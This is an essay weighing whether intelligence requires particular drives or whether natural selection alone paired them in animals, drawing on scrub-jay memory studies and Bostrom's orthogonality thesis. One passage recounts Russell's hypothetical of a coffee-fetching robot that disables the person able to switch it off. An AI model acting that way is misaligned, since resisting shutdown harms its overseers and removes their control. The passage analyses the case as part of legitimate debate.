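# Why Intelligence and Motive Occur Together in Evolved Animals: Constraint or Contingency

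## The pattern in animals and two explanations of it

Animals that can remember, predict and plan also have drives: hunger, thirst, fear, the urge to mate. Nobody has yet described an exception. One explanation is that no mind, animal or otherwise, can think without wanting certain things. The other is that a mind could think without those wants, but natural selection kept only the minds that helped their owners survive and breed. The choice between them matters outside zoology because it bears on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal.

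The western scrub-jay, a North American bird of the crow family, hides food when it is plentiful and digs it up when it is scarce. Nuts keep for months, but insects and larvae rot, so a jay does better if it remembers what it hid, where, and how long ago. Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, tested whether jays remember all three. Each bird hid peanuts in one half of a sand-filled ice-cube tray and wax-moth larvae, which jays prefer, in the other half. The two sessions were five days apart, and the bird got the tray back four hours after the second, so the larvae had been buried for either 4 hours or 124, depending on which food the bird hid first. Earlier trials had taught the birds that larvae go bad over the longer interval. Before the test, the experimenters removed all the food and put in fresh sand so that the birds couldn't find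 the food by sight or smell. When the larvae had been buried for 4 hours, most birds searched the larva side first, but after 124 hours every bird went first to the peanut side. Jays in a comparison group had always found fresh larvae, because the experimenters had replaced the old ones, and these birds went to the larva side after both intervals. This makes it unlikely that the other birds had forgotten the larvae sooner than the peanuts.

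Clayton and Dickinson called this memory "episodic-like" because behaviour alone cannot show whether a bird relives an event, as humans can in episodic memory, their recall of particular events. In *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) repeated the experiment with four trays, two of which the birds could not use until the search began. The extra trays removed an ambiguity, since a bird with only two places to look that avoids one ends up in the other whether or not it expects food there. Worsfold and colleagues report the same result as before, though only four of their eleven jays completed both tests.

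Planning is harder to demonstrate. *Time in mind* (2026), a review of research on time perception and memory, describes an experiment in which eight scrub-jays learned that one room reliably had breakfast and another did not. Until then the birds had received only powdered food, which a jay cannot hide, so no earlier reward could have taught them where to store it. One evening they unexpectedly got whole food items. Although they were not hungry, they hid an average of about 16 in the room without breakfast and about 5 in the other. They seemed to be providing for the next morning's hunger. Another explanation is that jays tend to store food wherever they have not seen that food before, without planning ahead. In *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* (2021), Amodio, Brea and colleagues tested nine birds of a related species in an experiment where the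 two explanations predicted opposite choices. The birds spread their food evenly over the three available rooms, which neither explanation had predicted. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024), a wider review, calls the evidence for planning in animals "highly controversial" but judges that the best of it comes from the crow family.

So the evidence for the jay's memory is stronger than the evidence for its foresight. The dispute over foresight matters less here than it might. A jay that imagines tomorrow's hunger would be cleverer than one that follows a rule of thumb for spreading its stores, but both would be using their intelligence to secure food.

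The same goes for other species. Researchers have looked for episodic-like memory in rodents, primates, birds and cephalopods (the group that includes cuttlefish), and most of what they have found concerns getting food. This is partly an effect of method, because an experimenter who wants an animal to reveal what it knows has to offer it something it wants, and food is convenient. A creature with an excellent memory and no wants would fail nearly every test in this literature. Some findings come from tasks that don't involve finding food. Dolphins, for instance, recalled where something had happened and which person had been involved, without being trained to attend to either. But dolphins, like all the other animals in these studies, still have motives that lead them to eat, flee and mate.

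### Intelligence, ends and fitness

Whether the pairing needs explaining depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whatever the ends are. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defines it by four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. Under that definition, nothing without motives can be intelligent, so no experiment on jays could help settle whether intelligence requires motives. Bostrom's narrower sense leaves that question open, so it is the useful one for asking what the pattern in animals means.

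An end, or motive, is a state of affairs that an agent's behaviour serves to bring about or avoid. Drives, such as hunger and fear, are evolved motives with their own internal signals. Many ends are not drives. Most adults have good reason to file a tax return, but, as Bostrom remarks, nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. Filing is an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. When a hungry jay probes the sand, probing is an instrumental goal and eating is a final one, at least for the jay.

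Eating also has a biological function, which is to increase fitness, an organism's expected success in leaving copies of its genes. Fitness explains why jays get hungry, but it isn't something they want. An animal could hardly use fitness to guide its behavior from moment to moment, because no sense organ registers copies of genes and the final count isn't settled until after the animal is dead. It can instead follow a signal that went along with fitness in the lives of its ancestors. A liking for sugar is the standard example. Sweetness usually meant ripe fruit, and ripe fruit meant energy, so the ancestors who liked it ate better and left more descendants. The liking spread without any of them needing to know about energy or descendants.

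Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls such signals "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. An animal that spits out a bitter berry rejects it by taste before the poison can kill the animal. The taste stands in for natural selection, but it is sometimes wrong. Heylighen's example is a sweet fruit that turns out to be poisonous. A more familiar example is a diet drink, which satisfies the liking for sweetness but supplies almost no energy. Selection removes animals whose signals systematically mislead them, but many errors remain, particularly where the surroundings have changed faster than the animals have.

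The jay's hoarding is a stand-in of this kind. Captive scrub-jays will hide stones when they have no suitable food. The urge also doesn't seem to follow the payoff closely. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* reports that the birds hid food about as readily when they would have to wait 49 hours to recover it as when they would wait one hour. It also notes that scrub-jays go on hiding food even when recovery never rewards them. This behavior is hard to see as a calculation about survival. The bird wants to hide things, and over the history of its species, birds that wanted to hide things tended to survive the winter.

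In these terms, the pattern is that intelligence in animals always comes with drives that served fitness in the past. This report calls the pattern "the coupling". The definition says "in the past" because a drive may no longer serve fitness, as the diet drink and the stones show.

### Two readings of the coupling

Intelligence and motive may occur together in animals because cognition cannot exist without particular ends (the constraint reading), or because natural selection made every animal mind and removed those whose cognition did not serve fitness (the contingency reading).

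On the contingency reading, animals have the ends they have because of the process that produced their minds, and a different process might have produced minds with different ends. In biology, "contingency" often refers to accident, as in the claim that the living world would look different today if some ancient lineage had died out in a bad season. This reading doesn't depend on such accidents, and the coupling of intelligence and motive could be completely regular within evolution. Bostrom would not be surprised if intelligent aliens that had evolved cared about food, injury and offspring much as we do, and someone who holds the contingency reading can consistently agree with him.

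The two readings therefore differ in what they imply for minds that natural selection did not make. If the constraint reading is right, any such mind will also have the particular ends, because a system without them would not be a mind. If the contingency reading is right, it may have or lack those ends, depending on what made it and how.

Much of the appeal of the constraint reading comes from a weaker idea, the some-ends claim, which says that cognition needs some end or other but sets no limit on which. The reasoning is that a system that ranked no outcome above any other would have no reason to pick one plan over another. Ma and Narayanan give a version of this argument. They argue that a purely predictive model captures which patterns follow which but doesn't rank those patterns as better or worse, and that goal-directed action needs such a ranking. If they are right, the some-ends claim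 follows. The constraint reading needs the much stronger particular-ends claim, that cognition needs certain specific ends, such as self-maintenance. Ma and Narayanan decline to go that far. In their view, survival is one difficult, long-running goal among others, and a sufficiently complex goal of another kind could lead to intelligence just as well.

One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It predicts tides, designs sieves and schedules surveys with great skill. The machine has an end, so it satisfies the some-ends claim. But it does not want food, safety, offspring or its own survival for their own sake, so if it could exist, the particular-ends claim would be false.

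The sand-counting machine might still guard its power supply, since it can't count sand once it stops running. Bostrom expects agents with a wide range of final goals to protect themselves for reasons like this. But the machine would be protecting itself only as a means to counting, and would let itself run down if that somehow got the sand counted. A defender of the particular-ends claim means an interest in staying in existence that comes before any such reasoning, and without which there would be no reasoner. That defender would do better to deny that the sand-counter is possible, since being able to describe it doesn't show that it is. Perhaps anything that really predicted and planned would have to be the kind of thing that keeps itself going, but that needs an argument, and the example doesn't supply one for either side.

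The contingency reading is compatible with the some-ends claim. Perhaps any mind must want something, and natural selection determined what animal minds want. Someone who believes both can accept the whole argument about planning and still expect sand-counters to be possible.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about possible minds. He writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, each point represents an agent that could exist. In other words, he claims that in principle "more or less any level of intelligence" could occur together with "more or less any final goal".

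He writes "more or less" to allow for exceptions, which he lists. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also says in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to build a highly intelligent agent with a goal of one's choosing.

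People who discuss the thesis often mean one of two claims. The possibility version is that high intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The stronger likelihood version is that intelligence is a poor guide to the final goals of the minds that actually get made. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the thesis as the claim that great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goals. That is all the possibility version requires, but the likelihood version could still be false if the process that makes the minds nearly always gives the intelligent ones the same goals.

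If intelligence and motive can vary freely, as Bostrom holds, one might expect the minds we know of to show many combinations of the two. Yet animals differ enormously in intelligence while pursuing the same family of ends: food, safety, mates and young. Someone who knew only about animals could reasonably suspect that other combinations are impossible. Heylighen argues along these lines that knowledge and values evolved together in living organisms, in the service of survival and growth, so treating them as independent is biologically unrealistic. This is plausible as a description of organisms, but it describes what evolution did, and so far it fits the contingency reading at least as well as the constraint reading. Ma and Narayanan warn against a similar inference about bodies, from the fact that every intelligent agent so far has been a living organism to the conclusion that intelligence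 requires being one.

The pattern extends to organisms with very little intelligence. A bacterium that senses the food around it thinning out will change direction until it is heading towards food again, though nobody considers it very intelligent. Ends of the kind animals have plainly do not require cognition. They also do not seem to change into something else as cognition increases, since jays and people still get hungry. The animal record contains no capable mind that lacks all of these ends. We should expect that gap if such minds are impossible, but also if they are possible and none has lasted under natural selection.

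## The argument that cognition requires particular ends

Anyone who holds the particular-ends claim has to explain why Bostrom's sand-counting machine could not exist. Four arguments from biology, psychology and philosophy suggest possible reasons. The machine might have no goals of its own because it isn't alive, it might be unable to tell what matters in a situation, it might have no way to acquire its one desire, or its internal states might not mean anything. Most of the people who developed these arguments were defending other conclusions, so it takes some care to judge how far each one supports the particular-ends claim.

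### Self-maintenance

Heylighen's argument starts from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's description of a living thing as an autopoietic, or "self-producing", system. A cell makes proteins and lipids, which form the membrane and machinery that produce more of them. The cell must take in food or light and get rid of waste to keep this process going, and it dies if the process stops. A flame also needs a steady supply of fuel, but unlike a living thing, it does nothing to find more. A thirsty animal looks for water, and a plant in dry soil sends its roots deeper.

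Because self-production can fail, some events help an organism continue and others threaten it. Heylighen takes this difference to be the origin of good and bad. Even the simplest cell acts on it when its membrane lets nutrients in and keeps toxins out. Evolution then added further vicarious selectors, which are internal stand-ins for natural selection. The later ones tend to respond to events further in the future. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, but an animal that can see the bush and imagine the pain can avoid stepping into it. On this view, thinking is the newest layer of a system for staying alive, and the older layers determine its purpose.

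Heylighen concludes only that intelligence cannot exist without "some in-built valuation mechanism", which is the some-ends claim. He also calls language models intelligent while denying that they have any drive to maintain themselves. A defender of the particular-ends claim needs further premises to derive it from his biology.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that general intelligence includes the ability to set one's own goals, that only self-producing systems can do this, and that the primary goal of every such system is to go on existing. If all of this is right, anything with general intelligence has staying alive as a goal, and a system that only counts sand is at best a tool for someone who wants sand counted.

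The claim about goal-setting is partly a matter of definition. Jaeger lists seven marks of general intelligence and grants that algorithms can handle reasoning, problem solving and learning, at least in part. Setting one's own goals is among the other four. But a system could be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense while pursuing goals someone else gave it. Jaeger also allows that algorithms may outdo people at specific cognitive tasks.

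Jaeger thinks a program's goals don't count because they come from the programmer, who writes the instructions and chooses the data. But the scrub-jay didn't choose its urge to hide food either, since that came from natural selection. Jaeger answers that nobody told the organism to stay alive. That is true, because natural selection is not a person, but it is hard to see why a jay would plan any worse if a person had deliberately given it the same urge. The line between a system's own goals and imposed ones may not be sharp either. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that each of four conditions it treats as essential to agency holds only relative to a chosen frame of reference. It offers no formal proof, and it leaves open whether intelligence requires agency.

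The claim that staying alive comes first has obvious counterexamples. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies of it. Jaeger discusses self-sacrifice in a footnote and explains most cases by inclusive fitness, which counts the copies of an organism's genes that its relatives pass on. This explains the bee, but it weakens the claim. If an animal will die whenever its death would leave more copies of its genes, then self-maintenance isn't its most basic end, and natural selection determines when that end gives way. The constraint reading was meant to derive the end from what it takes to be a mind. Jaeger treats human suicide as a separate exception and says that it takes considerable effort to override the survival instinct. That may be true, but people on hunger strike also rank something above staying alive, and they can negotiate, write statements and anticipate their opponents'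 moves as well as anyone else.

A defender can answer that the hunger striker's cells keep repairing themselves until death, and that an agent must maintain itself to exist at all, whatever it wants. Jaeger's distinction between the "constitutive" side of agency, which is self-production, and the "interactive" side, which is behaviour, allows for this answer. The answer accounts for the bee and the hunger striker, but only by making the claim much weaker. If cells maintain themselves regardless of what the person wants, their self-maintenance sets no limit on what the person can want, and an agent with a metabolism could have counting sand as its only desire.

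The argument gives good reason to think that living things, including bacteria and plants, are organised to maintain themselves, but it doesn't show that cognition requires such organisation. For minds that are not alive, it supports only the some-ends claim, unless there is a separate reason to think that a mind must be alive. Jaeger believes there is one, and it concerns how a thinker knows what to think about.

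### Relevance

A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives about 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences of moves. Heylighen takes these figures from work by the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues. The sequences outnumber the particles in the universe, so no computer could check them all. Ordinary life is harder still, because the possible actions aren't listed in advance. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the frame problem. A system that tries to work out every possible consequence of an action before taking it will never act.

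A planner therefore has to ignore nearly everything, and it has to do so without first examining each possibility, because that would take too much work. What it can safely ignore depends on what it is trying to achieve. An agent with no values would have no basis for ignoring one thing rather than another, so it would get stuck.

This is a strong argument for the some-ends claim. Whether it supports anything more depends on whether some ends narrow the search better than others. The goal of winning at chess hardly narrows it by itself, because it ranks finished games but doesn't show which moves lead to the good ones. Players narrow the search by judging unfinished positions, using rough values for the pieces and signs such as an exposed king. If these judgements let a player discard all but three of 30 possible moves at each turn, looking six turns ahead would mean considering 3<sup>6</sup>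 = 729 sequences instead of 30<sup>6</sup> = 729 million.

Survival, like winning at chess, is too general a goal to determine what to do next. It ranks whole lives, so an animal must still work out which immediate actions will help it live longer. Hunger and fear narrow the choices, much as the value of a rook does in chess. Natural selection shaped hunger and fear to serve survival and reproduction, while practice or programming shapes a player's judgements to serve winning. Chess programs have been beating world champions since the 1990s without any of the desires that animals have.

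Heylighen would still object to the sand-counter. He thinks an agent with one overriding goal brings the explosion back, because it has to assess every possible step by its effect on that goal. He imagines a machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. It replaces wooden parts with metal ones because of termites, and then has to prevent rust. If it replaces the metal with concrete, it has to prevent concrete rot. Animals avoid this, in his view, because they have many partly independent selectors, each of which reacts to its own part of the situation. If a twig cracks while an animal is approaching food, fear takes over without the animal having to recalculate its whole plan.

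This is a good objection to a machine that derives every decision afresh from its final goal, but a sand-counter needn't work that way. It could have thousands of rules of thumb about tides, weather and sieves, kept because they had led to better counts, and it could react to a torn sieve as quickly as the animal reacts to the twig. Having many local values is compatible with having one final goal, as with a chess player who has hundreds of them but may want only to win.

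*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason for thinking that chess is the wrong test. "Relevance realization" is the paper's term for picking out what matters in a situation. Chess is what Jaeger and colleagues call a small world, where the pieces, squares and legal moves are all settled before play begins. Organisms live in a large world, where nobody could list in advance the features that might matter. They argue that rules of thumb are not enough there, because an agent has to recognise what kind of problem it faces before it can pick a rule, and to do that it must already know which features to look at. Treating the choice of features as a further search problem doesn't help, because that search would need boundaries of its own, and setting them would require another search.

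Jaeger and colleagues conclude that algorithms can imitate parts of this process but cannot capture all of it. In their view, organisms manage it because things matter to them, and things matter to them because they can die. True motivation, they write, "can only arise from precariousness". With that premise, the relevance argument does lead to the claim that cognition requires particular ends. It also applies to every mind, because it denies that anything without a precarious existence could have one.

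The premise doesn't follow from the argument about large worlds. An agent that could die would face the same regress as one that couldn't, because there is no finite list of the features of a meadow that might bear on an animal's survival. The same is true of the features of a beach that might bear on counting sand. Jaeger and colleagues' example of a bacterium suggests that a built-in response stops the regress. The bacterium swims towards higher concentrations of sugar because countless generations of trial and error have left it with that response. It doesn't first consider what bears on its survival, and sometimes there is no food where the sugar is most concentrated. A built-in response to something else would stop the regress just as well. Mortality helps to explain why bacteria have this response and not another, but that explanation relies on natural selection.

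Defenders of the argument could reply that no fixed stock of responses is enough in a large world, so an agent needs a reason to keep producing new ones. In their view, a system that cannot perish, or at least be damaged, has no reason to act. But people often act for reasons that have nothing to do with their own survival. Someone who makes a will faces a large-world problem, since they have to think about tax, second marriages and quarrels that haven't happened yet, all for the sake of a time when they will be dead. That person is mortal and had mortal ancestors, which may be why human beings came to care about anything, but it doesn't follow that only mortal beings can care about things.

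Vervaeke's earlier account of relevance did not use the premise about mortality. It describes an agent that divides limited resources among competing goals and sets opposed strategies against each other, such as exploring new options and exploiting familiar ones. Jaeger and colleagues object that this account takes the agent's goals for granted, but that means it works with whatever goals the agent has. Without the premise about mortality, then, the relevance argument supports the some-ends claim for any mind, living or not, that faces more possibilities than it can check.

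### Learnability

Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005) argue in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas* that an agent cannot learn what to want from experience alone, even if it can learn its rules of thumb that way. They begin with David Hume's point that no description of how things are entails a conclusion about how they ought to be. The senses supply information about how things are, which does not include the value of an outcome. The same infant is something to care for to its parent, a meal to a predator, a home to a parasite, and an obstacle to an animal trying to get past. A learner that began with no preferences and only extracted patterns from what it sensed could learn all the facts about the infant without learning how to treat it. Some preferences must therefore be in place before learning starts.

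Tooby and colleagues think that humans start with a great many ends, because a standard that works for one kind of choice is useless for another. Flavour, for example, is a useful standard for choosing food but not for choosing friends. They also point out that city children often become afraid of snakes, spiders and the dark, but seldom of cars, stoves and stairs, which do injure them.

Tooby and colleagues reject the objection that children learn their values from the people around them. They argue that what people do is poor evidence of what they value, because an observer cannot see the options they considered and turned down. They add that members of a social species have conflicting interests, so an animal that simply adopted the values of others would lose out to neighbours that did not. Children are also not very good at adopting values. They refuse food that their parents urge on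 them and keep wanting things that adults punish them for.

None of this rules out a mixed view, on which a few built-in preferences, such as a liking for approval, account for most of what people value and culture accounts for the rest. But the mixed view includes the premise Tooby and colleagues most need, since a child who learns values by seeking approval already wants approval.

The argument therefore shows that a learner needs at least one end that it didn't learn, but not which one. Hume's point counts against the particular-ends claim, because if facts never settle values, no amount of knowledge about infants or sand rules out any attitude to them. In the example of the four organisms around the infant, the same facts already go with different ends. Tooby and colleagues say that animals value what they do because natural selection built their valuing circuits according to what had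 promoted reproduction in ancestral conditions. This explanation is very close to the contingency reading.

The other half of Tooby and colleagues' case, that motives and concepts evolved together and are often impossible to separate, is more useful to the constraint reading. They argue that an animal cannot prefer to be far from snakes unless it can recognise snakes, estimate distance, and apply some rule for how much worse each step closer would be. In humans and related species, the system also uses social information. Seeing another member of the species frightened by a snake increases the fear of snakes, but seeing one frightened by a rabbit does not have the same effect on the fear of rabbits. Tooby and colleagues see no way to divide this system into one part that contains knowledge about snakes and another that produces the aversion to them.

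Tooby and colleagues argue that values also affect what it makes sense to treat as true. Suppose an early human's shortest path runs under a tree, and there is one chance in a thousand that a leopard is in it. Walking around the tree is worthwhile if an attack would be more than 1,000 times as bad as the detour. An attack means death and the detour uses a few calories, so the walker should act as if the leopard is there, although it almost certainly isn't. Given the same evidence, a group hunting leopards might not bother to look in the tree. Tooby and colleagues suggest that the brain may even keep two estimates of how closely related two people are, one for deciding whom to help and one for avoiding incest, because mistakes do different amounts of harm in the two cases.

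If Tooby and colleagues are right, replacing an animal's ends would also change some of what it knows. This is a problem for the view that intelligence and goals can vary independently. But it concerns swapping the ends of an existing mind, and it doesn't show that only certain ends are possible. The walker and the hunter could be the same person on different days, with the same eyesight and the same understanding of leopards. The change of aim alters how much evidence the person needs before acting, but it doesn't make the person less intelligent. Tooby and colleagues also say that many systems share the ability to estimate distance, and that they aren't denying the existence of general mechanisms of motivation. A sand-counter would need concepts suited to sand, and it would have to balance the risk of missing a grain against the risk of counting one twice. The argument doesn't show that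 a sand-counter couldn't think, only that its thinking would differ from a jay's in many details.

Tooby and colleagues intend the barrier to apply to every learner that starts without built-in content, whatever it is made of, so the argument covers machines as well as animals. For both, it establishes only that cognition requires some ends. The specific list of food, mates, kin and snakes applies only to animals with the relevant evolutionary history.

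### Meaning

The remaining argument is about what makes a mental state mean anything. The number of rings in a tree trunk normally matches the tree's age in years, but a missing ring isn't a mistake, whereas a false belief about the tree's age is. So a state needs more than a reliable connection with something to represent it, because there must be a standard that the state can fail to meet.

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, in work mostly from the 1980s, based that standard on function. Animals still have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function, and a heart that has stopped pumping is failing at it. Millikan applies the same idea to the dance a honeybee performs when it returns to the hive. Other bees fly to the spot the dance indicates. This helped earlier bees when there was nectar at that spot, which is why bees still dance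 and follow dances. The dance therefore means that there is nectar at the spot, and it is false if there isn't any.

Some internal states reliably accompany a condition in the world. Dretske argues that such a state acquires the job of signalling that condition when it comes to control behaviour because of what it signals. Learning can bring this about within a single lifetime. After a young bird eats a foul-tasting butterfly, the state that accompanies the sight of those wings makes the bird keep away. If a harmless species with similar wings sets off the same state, the bird has made an error.

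Tooby and colleagues describe nearly the simplest possible case, a switch in an animal's nervous system that is set to 1 by day and 0 at night and controls when the animal sleeps. On their account, the setting is a belief, and it is true when it matches the condition the switch evolved to track. They divide its meaning into four parts: the condition it tracks, the inputs that flip it, the actions it controls, and whatever the rest of the system can infer from it.

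According to the argument for ends, a thinker must have states that can be true or false. States can be true or false only if they have functions, which they get only from a history in which something worked and persisted because it worked. Whether something works depends on a standard of success. The conclusion is that every thinker has such a standard somewhere in its history, and that in animals the standard was fitness.

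In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that has been a problem for accounts of this kind ever since. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact physical copy of him, which walks home and talks to his friends. Because the copy has no history, its states have no functions on Millikan's and Dretske's accounts, and so it has no beliefs. Many people find this absurd, but Millikan and Dretske both accept it. A defender can say that the theory is about what beliefs are in the actual world, and that intuitions about an imagined duplicate are weak evidence against it, just as chemists don't revise their account of water because we can imagine a different liquid that looks the same.

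That may save the theory but makes it less useful to the constraint reading. The copy would find its way home as reliably as Davidson would. If intelligence is skill at prediction and planning, the copy seems to have it. If the copy isn't really predicting anything, because its states are about nothing, then it has something else that guides its behavior just as well, and the theory doesn't limit which ends this other thing could serve.

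Even if the whole account is correct, it establishes functions, which are not the same as ends. The sleep switch has the function of tracking daylight, but the animal need not want to track daylight, let alone want fitness. The standard of success can also vary. In Dretske's account of learning, it depends on what the learner finds rewarding. Millikan extends her notion of function to tools and words, which people keep copying because they are useful. So if a machine's internal states had persisted because they led to accurate counts of sand, those states could be about sand, and the machine would be in error when it missed a grain. The account therefore supports only the some-ends claim, for both living and non-living minds. To support a stronger claim, it would have to make natural selection the only possible source of functions, and neither Millikan nor Dretske does that.

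## The argument that selection kept only minds that served fitness

On the contingency reading, cognition doesn't require particular ends, and thinking animals all want much the same things because of their ancestry. Minds that put their intelligence to other uses left few descendants or none, so they are missing from the animals we see. Medieval churches give a similarly one-sided impression of medieval builders. Most of the churches still standing are solid, but the badly built ones fell down, so the survivors don't show that all medieval builders built well.

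### Evolved aliens and artificial minds

Bostrom compares an intelligent alien with an artificial mind. If the alien evolved, he would expect it to have motives related to food, air, temperature, injury, disease, predators and offspring, even if it shared no ancestor with anything on Earth. If its species was social, it might also be loyal to its group, resent members who take without giving, and perhaps care about its reputation. An artificial mind, he writes, "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". The motives of a machine built by humans could therefore be less like ours than the alien's are. On this view, we can predict these motives from a mind's history of natural selection but not from its intelligence.

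Both readings fit the alien, but they differ on the artificial mind, where Bostrom relies on how easily we can conceive of one that only counts sand.

Even for the alien, a history of selection predicts the general kind of motive better than its details. Bostrom quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist seems to have thought the woman was attractive in herself, to any observer. A giant insect that had evolved would presumably want a mate of its own species.

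In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask how much else about human motives depends on the details of our history. They guess that human kindness began as a side effect of prediction. Our ancestors needed to know who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Other people's brains resembled their own, so they could use their own brains as a model, but they couldn't keep the model fully separate from their own feelings. In their view, that is why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. A species that was good at arithmetic before it began to live in groups might instead have evolved a rule for helping a relative who shares 50 per cent of its descent more than one who shares 12.5 per cent. It might feel nothing for strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they would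 be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders like us.

The contingency reading doesn't need to claim that animal motives are a historical accident. An animal that has to find its own food does better if something makes it look for food when it runs short, so hunger, or something like it, should evolve almost anywhere. Friendship is probably less predictable. In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine intelligent birds that feel it is correct to have a prime number of stones in a nest. One of the birds would be surprised to meet aliens with a sense of humour, but she can imagine love and friendship arising in quite a few evolved species. She is less optimistic about a machine the aliens might build.

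She is pessimistic because a different process would make the machine. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on the site, compares natural selection with gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their numerical parameters to reduce error. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, and everything natural selection encoded about building a brain had to fit into it. This limit favours simple solutions. Our ancestors did better if others took them for good friends, and it takes less genetic information to make an ape a real friend than to give it a complete guide to when pretending is safe. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters directly, so it can store far more separate patterns and has less need for such simple solutions. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it would produce different motives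 even in a copy of the environment where humans evolved. Nobody has run that experiment, and they acknowledge that biologists are still guessing how friendship and honesty evolved.

Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett had argued that an animal's knowledge of snakes is inseparable from its fear of them, but Tooby also thinks that very different minds are possible. *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) describes the brain as a bundle of specialised programs, each good at one kind of problem and poor at the rest. Programs became part of the brain to the extent that they "regulated behavior to produce descendants". In his view, natural selection has tested only a tiny subset of the programs that could exist. The two positions are compatible. The system that recognises snakes may also produce the aversion to them in one kind of brain, while another kind connects the same knowledge to indifference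 or affection, much as some people who know a great deal about snakes keep them as pets.

Tooby calls the artificial systems of 2015 "Buddhas", meaning teachers that contemplate without desire, although he allows that they may have trivial motivations. *The selfish machine*, an essay that restates the contingency reading before questioning it, says that two equally clever entities could have "totally different aims, or none at all". The contingency reading doesn't require that an intelligent entity could have no aims, since it is compatible with the some-ends claim.

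### Intelligence as a means

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a well-known version of the argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In *We’re told to fear robots*, an adaptation from the book published in Popular Science, he defines intelligence as the ability to use novel means to attain a goal, but says "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence". He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because it "just so happens" that natural selection, a competitive process, produced it. He thinks a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, cartoon creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. He compares the fear that intelligent machines will try to conquer us to a fear that jet planes will start seizing cattle because they fly better than eagles.

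Pinker's definition distinguishes intelligence from goals, but different things can still be inseparable. An object's shape isn't its size, yet nothing has a shape without having a size. On the some-ends claim, intelligence needs a goal in roughly the same way. But any shape can come in any size, and to defend the contingency reading, Pinker also has to show that goals can vary that freely, which a definition can't do. The jet plane comes closer, because engineers really did reproduce an animal's ability without the animal's motives. But people who think cognition depends on self-maintenance don't think flight does, so they can accept the example.

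The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, make a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They compare intelligence to horns and claws, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to dominate others. Organisms have goals such as survival because natural selection wired them into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems did not evolve this way, so in them "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

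Zador and LeCun support this by comparing intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females don't seek dominance. If the sexes differ in this way within a species, intelligence alone doesn't produce the wish to dominate. This is good evidence about dominance, but dominance is only one of the drives that have served fitness. Female elephants still eat, avoid danger and protect their calves. The comparison shows that selection can give different drives to similarly intelligent animals, but it doesn't include an intelligent animal that lacks drives that have served fitness.

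When LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that a machine could protect itself without having a survival instinct. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that switches off the person. Suppose the person has probability *p* of stopping the robot. The robot gets the coffee with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and with certainty if it presses the button, so it will press the button however small *p* is. Zador answered that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button could also end the errand, with probability *q*, the robot should press it only when *q* is smaller than *p*.

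LeCun first replied that the robot no longer has a reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. An instrumental goal differs from a drive in this way, since an animal that has just eaten still fears predators. Russell and LeCun disagreed about how dangerous such a machine would be and how easily people could prevent the danger, but neither thought it needed a built-in desire to survive. To that extent, both accepted the contingency reading.

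### What a brain costs

Brains use a lot of energy, so an animal that doesn't use its brain to increase its fitness is worse off than one with a smaller brain. If brains used no energy, natural selection could have left some minds that didn't serve fitness alone. A jay that used its memory to arrange pebbles by colour would gain no fitness from the memory, but it would lose none either, as long as it still found time to eat.

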